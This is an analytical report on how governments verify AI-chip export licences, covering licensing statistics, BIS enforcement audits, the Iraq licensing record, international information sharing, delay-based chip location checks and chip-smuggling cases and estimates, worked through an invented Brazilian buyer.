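Officials can conclude that BIS permitted up to 4,000 accelerators, that exporters declared shipping 2,500, and that a company under the same owner wants 1,500 more. They can't conclude that the 2,500 are running in Campinas, because an export declaration shows only that the goods left the country. They also can't conclude that anyone has diverted the remaining 1,500 that BIS permitted, or that the buyer is training a model, since it could use the same hardware to run finished models for Brazilian banks.

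The second application is for exactly the number of accelerators left on the first licence, which suggests that SAC Nuvem's order is a replacement. BIS can ask whether it is and, if so, reduce the first licence to 2,500 when it approves the second. Without that reduction, the group will hold permission for 5,500 accelerators, a total that appears in neither application.

An analyst who still has doubts should tell investigators specifically what looks wrong, rather than just reporting "possible diversion." For example, if the analyst reports that a site's power supply is too small for the accelerators it has ordered, investigators know to start with the electricity contract.

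### What British licensing figures leave out

The Brazilian example depends on officials being able to get complete data out of their own systems. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit, which licenses exports, could not always do so. According to the UK government, the unit made 10,921 decisions in 2025 on standard licences, which let one exporter send stated goods to a stated recipient. It issued 10,416 licences, refused 501 and revoked four. The total was 4% lower than in 2024, partly because staff were learning a new computer system.

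The Export Control Joint Unit began moving from its old system, SPIRE, to a new one, LITE, in 2021. As more applications went through LITE, staff found that they couldn't extract comprehensive and accurate data from it. For the first three quarters of 2024, the published breakdowns of standard licences by destination left out everything LITE had handled, which was 2,223 decisions according to the unit's *Strategic export controls*. Someone comparing licences for India in 2023 and 2024 could have mistaken the change of software for a fall in trade.

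The government's statisticians responded by downgrading the whole series. Since the release for the first quarter of 2024, they have labelled it "Official Statistics in Development", which means the figures are undergoing major changes that could affect their quality. The data have been complete again since the release for the second quarter of 2025, and LITE handled about 88% of that year's decisions, but the label will remain until the unit has full confidence in its new methods. The practice is worth copying because it warns users without withdrawing the numbers.

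The value of licences is even less reliable as a measure of trade. It fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure is more than a third of the value of all the goods Britain exported that year, so it can't reflect real sales of controlled items. Exporters declare the value themselves, and the government believes that some ask for far more than they expect to ship to avoid exceeding the limit. "Open" licences generally have no limit on quantity, and the unit issued 247 of them in 2025.

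Outsiders can do little to correct for this. The government publishes no figures for actual exports under licences, according to *UK Export Licence Data* by the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), which republishes the licensing data in searchable form. CAAT obtained the names of companies applying for military licences through freedom of information requests, but could not reliably match them to the published licences. Officials are better placed because the Export Control Joint Unit shares information about some licences with the customs authority, according to its *Export licensing statistics*.

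The unit also shares details of certain applications with the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, for their advice. Few countries state so plainly that an intelligence agency reads licence applications. Most people with access to the two systems can open individual licences, but only the unit's policy team can download combined reports. This protects exporters' secrets but leaves very few people able to look for patterns across many cases.

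### Spreadsheets in Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the customs declarations that British campaigners lack, and one of its offices has produced statistical reports that combine licence applications with customs records. An archived list of BIS's published analyses includes only one report on how fully exporters used their licences, covering 2014.

Auditors have criticised this part of the bureau's work for decades. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (June 1999) concluded that the licensing system had major limitations and needed replacing. GAO's *Analysis of Data for Exports Regulated by the Department of Commerce* (2006) cited an earlier finding that BIS had not comprehensively analysed what exporters actually shipped. GAO's staff had trouble getting the shipment data from the department.

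The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) described how BIS specialists look for goods that may be on their way to Russia. They search millions of shipping records by hand and track suspicious ones in spreadsheets, because the bureau's case system can't merge data from different sources. One specialist looked at the past 12 months of shipments, while another went back five years. Some new staff lacked the clearance to search certain databases, so they worked from extracts that colleagues gave them. With these methods, whether anyone connected Serra Azul with SAC Nuvem would depend largely on which specialist handled the file.

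The same auditors found that staff did not always act on what they had learned. BIS is supposed to open an investigative lead whenever an end-use check finds signs of a violation, but it had not done so in seven of 38 cases. It also keeps a watch list so that reviewers look harder at later applications from doubtful buyers. Of 94 checks in which officials couldn't confirm the buyer's account, 15 had not led to a listing, and staff made another 19 listings only after the auditors asked about them. One buyer was not listed for 706 days. In June, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found 13 more missing entries among checks in China and Hong Kong. Until staff add a buyer to the list, the official who handles its next application gets no warning from the list about the earlier check.

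According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), the reviewing departments lack ready access to licence information because of how the systems are laid out. BIS processes applications on an unclassified system and sends them out for review through a classified one that Defense runs. It stores its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which only a few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials did not always know that a report on a buyer existed. Some reviewers had recommended refusing an application only to start the formal dispute process, in which everyone receives the full file. Counts of disagreements between departments therefore include some cases in which a reviewer only wanted to see the file.

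GAO also found that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the number of applications processed rose 53% between 2013 and 2023. Most of the bureau's growth went to enforcement and to a new office for the security of communications technology.

Little of this had improved by late 2026. Commerce agreed with all four GAO recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it planned no further response, and GAO lists all four as open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted both of the inspector general's June recommendations and plans to overhaul its computer systems, including the case system. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026, while Transport Topics reported staff turnover of nearly 20% across the bureau. More investigators will help only if the bureau still has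 staff to sort the applications that should give them leads.

The reference lists are also out of date. Analysts compare buyers with the Entity List, and BIS added no one to it between October 2025 and July 2026, according to Elizabeth Warren's letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and a critic of the administration, but anyone can check her claim against the official register. A subsidiary opened in that period would not have matched any entry.

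### Iraq, 1985 to 1990: the information was in the files

Better software would probably not have changed the outcome of the Commerce Department's licensing for Iraq. GAO's *U.S. Military Items Exported or Transferred to Iraq in the 1980s* (1994) counted 771 dual-use licences, worth $1.5 billion, that the department approved between 1985 and 1990. The department refused 39 applications and returned 323, mostly because they were incomplete.

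These totals also depend on how returned applications are counted. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), when Commerce released its list in March 1991 it reported 362 rejected applications, a figure that combines refusals and returns. Commerce approved 95% of applications if the returned ones are excluded and 68% if they are included. The same choice affects current debates about China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the approval rate for exports to China between 2018 and 2022 was about 93% without returned applications and 73% with them.

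Most of the approved value was never exported. Three licences for heavy trucks accounted for more than $1 billion, but the buyers withdrew at the last minute. The New York Times (1991) reported that exporters shipped about $500 million in all. Adding up the licences would therefore have overstated the trade threefold.

Test equipment for military radar did arrive, and some of the applications were frank about the intended use. In December 1987 a German company exporting from the United States applied to send machine tools and lasers to Nassr for work that included "rocketcases". The Wisconsin Project found that Commerce approved both sales within two months.

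The files also had enough information to group some buyers by owner. In November 1986 the Defense Department warned Commerce in writing that an Iraqi site called Sa'ad 16 was working on missiles. An Iraqi letter from earlier that year, mentioned in an internal Commerce memo, gave "Research and Development Center" as another name for the site. In January 1987 Commerce approved $850,000 of measuring and testing equipment for the Center. According to the Wisconsin Project, Commerce later declined to attend a CIA meeting on Iraqi buyers because its "judgment might be contaminated".

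Commerce officials told GAO that they had little legal basis to refuse the licences. Iraq was not on the list of countries under national security controls, and the State Department had taken it off the list of states that support terrorism in 1982. State also recommended approval in 58 of the 63 cases it saw. The Wisconsin Project replied that Commerce's regulations let it refuse goods that could help a nuclear or missile programme. The Project has the stronger argument on the rocket cases, because the stated use was a reason to refuse. But the White House and the State Department supported a policy of trading with Iraq, which would have made it hard for any licensing official to act on the evidence.

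Officials then altered the records. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a House subcommittee asked for a list of the licences. An anonymous tip led its staff to ask the department's inspector general whether anyone had changed the list, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Probes Records of High-Tech Sales to Iraq* (1992) reported that the inspector general found changes to 68 of the 771 entries, and that officials had also altered the department's permanent files. On the truck licences, "vehicles designed for military use" had become "commercial utility cargo trucks" or simply "vehicles". Someone had also deleted a note that the buyer of the radar test equipment was involved in military matters.

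One official said the truck entries needed clarifying because the bureau did not license military trucks. The inspector general called the changes to the entries "unjustified and misleading", and the Justice Department opened an inquiry. A Commerce spokeswoman pointed out that the law barred the department from publishing applicants' names. That law would explain why the public list left out the sellers, but not why it described the trucks differently.

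The altered entries came to light because someone talked and because the subcommittee's staff could compare the list with other information. A new licensing system should not depend on either, so it should keep every earlier version of an entry and the name of whoever changed it. An outside body such as GAO should also keep copies made at regular intervals.

### What governments tell one another

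A buyer can also split its purchases among several countries, as Iraq did for its weapons programmes, so that no single government has a record of the total. Governments can exchange some of this information through three arrangements, but none of these circulates the applications themselves.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement report to one another on exports to non-members. Twice a year they exchange figures for deliveries of major weapons and totals for the dual-use items on a "sensitive" list. They report each refusal to export a sensitive item within 60 days, naming the buyer and the reason. If a member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years, it must tell the others, but it can still go ahead.

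The Australia Group is stricter about refusals. A member that receives an application essentially identical to one another member has refused must consult that member before approving it. "Essentially identical" means the same agent or chemical, or equipment of similar performance, for the same consignee. A buyer can avoid a match by using a different company name, so the rule depends on how well members trace names and owners. The rule also doesn't cover refusals under "catch-all" rules, which governments use to stop unlisted goods that they suspect are going to weapons programmes.

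The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives reports of actual exports. States with an Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the agency's inspection powers, must report each export of listed nuclear equipment and materials within 60 days of the end of the quarter. They must give the item, quantity, date and intended place of use. The list covers goods made specially for nuclear work, such as centrifuge parts and reactor-grade graphite, but not dual-use items like Corbel's pressure gauges.

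| Arrangement | What governments share | What they withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | Arms deliveries by recipient state; totals for sensitive dual-use exports; individual refusals of sensitive items | Buyers' names for approved dual-use sales; sales to other members |
| Australia Group | Refusals, with the item and consignee | Approved sales; details of applications still under review |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Individual exports of listed nuclear items, with the place of use | Refusals, prices, dual-use goods; other states do not see the reports |

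Governments share refusals more readily than approvals because a refusal discloses a suspicion about one buyer, while a list of approvals would reveal their exporters' customers to competing countries. So members can warn one another about a buyer but can't add up what it has already bought. Five countries could each approve a modest order for the same buyer and never learn of the other four orders.

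Wassenaar's membership is another reason for caution. Russia is a member, so a government that doesn't want Moscow to know which buyers it suspects has a motive to say little. Neither China nor Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a member. The control-list entry BIS uses for those chips is American, so Wassenaar members have no agreed duty to report refusals under it.

Direct agreements may fill part of the gap. BIS's annual report says that trade agreements reached in 2025 commit several countries to align their controls with American ones and coordinate enforcement, though the report doesn't mention sharing licence data. Warren asked in her letter whether BIS was still sending representatives to the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, and whether its staff could still hold routine discussions with trading partners.

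Under the IAEA's system, unlike the other two, the agency can ask the importing state to confirm what the exporting state reported, and can investigate if the two accounts differ. A similar rule for accelerators would let BIS ask Brazil how many had reached Campinas. If Brazil answered 2,500, the American customs figure would be right and the remaining 1,500 probably never left the factory. If it answered 3,200, some had arrived by a route that American customs did not record.

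## Checking whether filings are true

By the time its accelerators arrive, Serra Azul, the invented Brazilian buyer, has told BIS who owns it, what it ordered, where it will keep the chips and who will use them. An analyst who combines records may notice that two of these claims conflict, but to find out which is false, someone has to compare them with evidence the company doesn't control. Officials have five ways to do this, and Congress may soon add a sixth, the timed signal in the last row.

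| Check | A false claim it can catch | A false claim it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the parties | "No restricted company owns us," if public records show otherwise | The same claim from a firm whose owners appear in no public record |
| Visit before the licence | "We run a working data centre" | "We will keep the chips" |
| Laboratory test | "These chips are below the limit" | Anything about the buyer |
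| Visit after delivery | "The chips are in our racks" | "They will still be here next month" |
| Hidden tracker | "The crates are going to Campinas" | "The chips will stay where we unpack them" |
| Timed signal from the chip | "The chips are in Brazil" | "Only Brazilian banks use them" |

### Screening the parties

Officials start by checking names, because this takes little effort and needs nobody's consent. They compare the parties on an application with the Entity List, an internal watch list and the Unverified List, which names foreign companies that BIS has tried and failed to confirm as genuine. Exporters must also screen their customers and follow up warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business.

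*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide first published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends stricter screening for risky chip sales. Exporters would use specialised software to search company registers and other public records for links between the buyer and a restricted firm. The guide rates this as moderately effective, though each search describes the buyer only as it was that day.

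It rates paper trails lower. An auditor would pick chips at random and follow each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts to its final location. That is practical when Nvidia or a server maker sells directly to the user. But distributors pass many chips to small resellers around the world, and an American auditor has no automatic right to see a foreign reseller's books. Sellers can also forge documents, so the method is unlikely to catch a sophisticated offender.

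### Visiting before approval

During a pre-licence check in Campinas, an officer could read the electricity contract and ask the managers to explain why they need 4,000 accelerators. The company still wants its licence at this point, so it has a strong reason to cooperate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely makes these checks. It completed 54 in fiscal 2025, according to its annual report, or about one for every 560 applications it processed in calendar 2025. More visits would add to the delays that exporters already complain about, but a few dozen more would add little if BIS kept them for first-time buyers of large quantities.

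### Testing the chips

The January 2026 chip rule, in the Federal Register, sets conditions for the American laboratory that tests a seller's chips before they go to China. The laboratory must do the testing in the United States. It can't have a financial interest in any party to the sale or be controlled by a company based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. It chooses its own sample from each batch and checks it against the specifications in the seller's application. A small sample is usually enough, because a false specification would normally apply to the whole batch.

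BIS may not learn much from this. The rule covers only models already on sale in the United States, where customers measure performance themselves, so a designer would struggle to understate a chip's power. The laboratory's most useful finding may be that a crate contains H200s and none of the more powerful Blackwell chips.

The seller pays for this and has to ship chips made in Taiwan across the Pacific and back on their way to China. BIS's paperwork estimate leaves out the freight and the laboratory's fee. The exporter also reports the results to BIS. It would be safer if the laboratory sent BIS a copy directly.

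### Visiting after delivery

Nearly all of BIS's end-use checks take place after the goods have arrived. In fiscal 2025, BIS made 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after arrival. Officers posted to American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the year's checks.

BIS had only 11 such officers, plus one analyst, in ten locations during fiscal 2022 and 2023, when it recorded 2,988 checks. If those 11 had made every check, each would have averaged about 136 a year, but they had some help, mainly from agents who flew out from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) doesn't show what a visit costs, because it includes end-use checks in a $239 million request for defence-related work that also covers licence reviews and other enforcement.

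After a visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings. A check is favourable if the buyer is using the item as the licence requires and unfavourable if there are signs of a violation. It is unverified if the officer couldn't complete it, for example because the company refused access or had left the address.

The annual report doesn't give the ratings for the year's checks. The best public figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which counted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 38 of them (about 6%) unfavourable and 94 (14%) unverified. BIS told the auditors that the combined figure of almost 20% showed the checks were effective. It does show that staff can pick out doubtful buyers, but not how common violations are, because staff chose these shipments for looking suspicious and an unverified rating may mean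 only that an office had closed. The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. Less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

The auditors reviewed 157 of the Russia-related checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other evidence in BIS's case system to support the rating. In seven cases staff couldn't find any documents at all, including the officer's own report of the visit. A supervisor who approves a rating without seeing the photographs or invoices relies on the officer's word.

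### Access in China

Visits are usually by appointment. BIS staff notify the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date through the embassy and the host authorities. This lets a host government delay a check.

China has used this power, leaving requests for checks unanswered for long periods. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, its Ministry of Commerce arranges visits by American officials and normally sends someone along. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start adding the company to the Unverified List, which stops exporters from using licence exceptions to supply that company. After another 60 days, BIS could begin moving the company to the Entity List. The policy gave Chinese companies a reason to press their government to allow visits.

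| Fiscal year | Post-shipment checks recorded for China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The number almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began as BIS announced the policy. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, so the threat probably explains only part of the rise. The figures don't separate the mainland from Hong Kong.

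The table's figures also overstate what officers did. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that 23 of the 642 checks never took place. Another 76 had stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Managers learned of this from the auditors, because the case system doesn't send reminders. BIS is therefore responsible for some of the gaps in its knowledge of Chinese buyers.

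The auditors calculated that BIS selected about one in 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check. BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are harmless or outside its rules. That is fair, and the share of licensed shipments checked would be a better measure. The auditors also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that its officers' access varies and that a target would encourage hurried visits. But it already sets annual targets for end-use checks, so it could also set one for the riskiest shipments.

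### What a visitor can verify

An officer who counts 2,500 accelerators in Campinas needs to know whether they are the ones on the licence. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show companies' cumulative shipments, and that its rules don't generally require data centres to keep inventories. Only pre-approved data centres must keep an inventory log and report to BIS twice a year. Any rule that relies on visits should require the buyer to file serial numbers when the chips arrive.

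Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China, in which inspectors saw dummy equipment in place of servers that had already gone. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm their guides' identities and check that the machines work.

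Live video is a cheaper substitute for a visit. Staff carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor tells them which racks to open. The auditor can make unpredictable requests to guard against recorded or AI-generated footage, but the evidence is still weaker than an inspector's own observation.

Officials could also ask the owner to send a few chips, chosen at random by serial number, to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose Serra Azul reports 4,000 accelerators in Campinas, but 1,500 are somewhere else. If officials ask for five, the chance that all five are in Campinas is 0.625⁵, or about 10%, so they would have about a 90% chance of discovering the problem. If only 40 were missing, they would have to ask for nearly 300 to be 95% sure of finding one.

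The requests should disrupt data centres very little. In one group of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, operators already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. The requests would burden embassies more, since they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a substitute chip. BIS would also need a register of who owns which chip, which it doesn't have.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

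None of these checks tracks goods between the factory and the data centre. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice, that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they considered likely to end up in China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the Reuters report.

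A tracker can show that a shipment declared for one country went to another, and prosecutors may be able to use the record. But it follows the packaging or the server, so it can't show who uses the chips after the buyer unpacks them. It also helps only with shipments that officials already suspect. The device is cheap, and most of the expense is probably paying investigators to watch and follow it. Because the trackers are secret, honest foreign buyers may now wonder whether their own deliveries contain one. Reason, a libertarian magazine, took the tactic as a sign that the controls themselves were flawed.

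### Chips that report their location

Recent AI chips contain a secret key that is unique to each chip, which lets a distant computer confirm which chip it is talking to. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to use this to estimate a chip's location:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back.
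3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the chip can be no further away than *c* × *t* / 2. In 20 milliseconds, light in a vacuum covers about 6,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 3,000 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels about a third more slowly, which reduces the limit to about 2,000 kilometres. The larger limit is safer for an official making an accusation, because the smaller one assumes that the signal went through fibre all the way.

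If the server is in Singapore, a 2,000-kilometre circle around it barely reaches Hainan, the island at China's southern tip, but a 3,000-kilometre circle includes Hong Kong and Shenzhen. So a 20-millisecond reply doesn't rule out southern China. A chip in Johor, just across the strait, should reply much faster. A chip that replies in three milliseconds must be within 450 kilometres, and no part of China is that close.

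A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route also causes delay. A rule should therefore make the owner responsible for obtaining a fast reply from a nearby server. If the owner can't, officials have a reason to visit but not yet proof of diversion.

With several servers, officials can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small test of this on a rented cloud machine. The timings were compatible with the machine's true location and ruled out nine of 11 false ones around the world, but not the other two, which would matter if either were in a prohibited country. One of the 169 measuring points gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong,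 so whoever runs such a system has to check the servers' locations as well as the chips'.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours this method over GPS, which is more precise but easier to fake. Replies can still mislead if someone interferes with the network or takes control of a server. Avellar and Grunewald propose reducing this risk by registering each chip at a particular site and placing servers close to the countries of most concern. They estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest annual figure would buy about 400 H100s at roughly $30,000 each. A chip can reply only when it is running and connected, so this method cannot locate chips during shipping and storage, when a hidden tracker is most useful.

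In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia wouldn't discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to install it, and anyone with diverted chips presumably won't. Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing a way to check a chip's location from its reply times, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

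Some owners will not want a foreign company to know where their chips are, and Chinese authorities already suspect that location-checking features hide back doors. The delay between chip and server usually gives too rough a location to identify a building, unless the server is very close. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version, in which the chip measures the delay itself and proves only that it is in an allowed area.

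The harder objection is that a chip's location doesn't identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that tracking isn't feasible on a large scale, which is less convincing now that Nvidia is building it, but the point about users is right. An auditor would have to check a data centre's claims about its customers against its records of how much computing it supplied to each one.

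### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders expected to release the text within days. The bill isn't yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

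The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical talks, according to Newsroom America. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's development work makes his account plausible.

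The committee's version of the Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters hope. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require exporters, as far as practicable, to secure their chips with a mechanism that can reveal diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a reader with no legal training, points out that one mechanism would be enough and that Commerce would choose it. Inspections would qualify if they were "periodic", even if they were announced in advance.

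Commerce could also choose company attestations, which are signed statements that the chips are where they should be. If it relied on these alone, it would be using one filing to check another. Congress could prevent this by requiring at least one mechanism that doesn't depend on the owner's word.

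## Estimating what the filings miss

BIS can send an officer to inspect the building in Campinas because Serra Azul named it, but it can't inspect a data centre that nobody has told it about. A government therefore has to estimate how much its records leave out before relying on them.

A large cluster of chips can be missing from the records because the law did not require anyone to report it, because someone reported it falsely, or because someone who needed a licence never applied. BIS can address the first problem by changing its rules, but it needs inspections to catch false reports and investigations to find people who never applied. Cases of all three have come to light since 2024, though courts have decided very little about them.

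### Rentals that nobody had to report

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-east Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally lawful before the November 2026 chip rule, and nobody had to report them to BIS. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That is more than three times the number of H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China since Washington began to license those sales, which is about 40,000.

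Whether Megaspeed only rented out its chips is in dispute. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026) on 17 November. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments didn't say which records had aroused suspicion, so outsiders can't tell whether a filing helped. They were also responding to critical press coverage and had a motive to present the monitoring as a success.

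In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if Nvidia is right, tens of thousands of chips in warehouses would need explaining, because a cloud company earns nothing from chips it hasn't installed. An outside count by serial number would be more reliable than Nvidia's assurance.

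On 8 December prosecutors made the first formal allegation (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They accuse Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, of using his own companies as a front for server orders that were really for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive, and no court has tested the charge. Megaspeed is not a defendant. The indictment doesn't accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026), and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

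If the charges are true, Megaspeed's rental business would have made its enormous orders look normal. A rule requiring it to report its large customers would have given investigators something to compare with those orders.

### False papers

The Super Micro case, in which inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers, is the best documented example of false papers. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-east Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and the buyer's executives prepared documents naming the buyer as the end user, although many of the real users were in China. They say at least $510 million of servers went to China without a licence in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

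The documents that prosecutors describe were meant for the manufacturer's compliance staff, who had to approve the orders. A sale to a South-east Asian company for its own use generally needed no licence at the time, so BIS had no application naming the end user. An official who asked to see the manufacturer's files would have found the wrong end user named in them.

The manufacturer's staff had doubts, and as the orders grew they held shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a commentary on the indictment. Prosecutors allege that two defendants worked to get the holds lifted, and that false leases made it appear that the buyer had enough data-centre space. A rough estimate of the servers' power needs would have cast doubt on the leases. Press reports place the buyer in Bangkok, and Grunewald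 notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

When prosecutors announced the charges, they didn't explain what had prompted the investigation. In October Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges and is awaiting trial, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea doesn't settle how many servers reached China or what the other defendants knew.

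### No application at all

Some sellers skip the licensing system. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand (Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). They allegedly planned to export the chips without the required licences, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). In another case, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). An analyst would not expect to find either scheme in licence applications.

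Sales missing from export filings may be recorded in the buyer's country, since lenders presumably want to know what their money is buying and have no reason to hide breaches of American law. Grunewald cites reports on Chinese financing documents which indicate that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, on this evidence, is a company that distributes drones, and the seller was an arm of a business that retails alcohol over the internet. Moonshot disputes the documents. In *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, Haslam (2026) reported on a Chinese data centre connected to a $14 million loan.

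A chip designer can't easily supply the missing records. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in early December that diversion was hard to control because it probably began with Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That fairly describes how distributors sell chips, although Nvidia managed to count most of Megaspeed's chips once the government asked it to.

### Adding up the missing chips

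By mid-November, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Those cases cover only what investigators found, and several groups have tried to estimate the total.

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early guess that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). For 2024 it estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). Washington had tightened the controls in October 2023, which gave smugglers more to gain. But CNAS had very little information when it made the first guess, so nobody can say how much of the increase was real.

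The 2025 estimate relies partly on advertisements by Chinese dealers. Where dealers stated their stock, advertisements for servers offered an average of about 1,200 chips and those for single cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and two dealers can advertise the same chips.

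*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated the total in two ways. The first method listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, then scaled the list up to allow for undetected cases. The second multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Both estimates are in H100-equivalents, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 and the resale method about 700,000. Blending the two gave 660,000 by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's AI computing power.

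The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain that many more chips leave the factories than appear in data centres outside China, and support this with trade statistics.

| Estimate | Method | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
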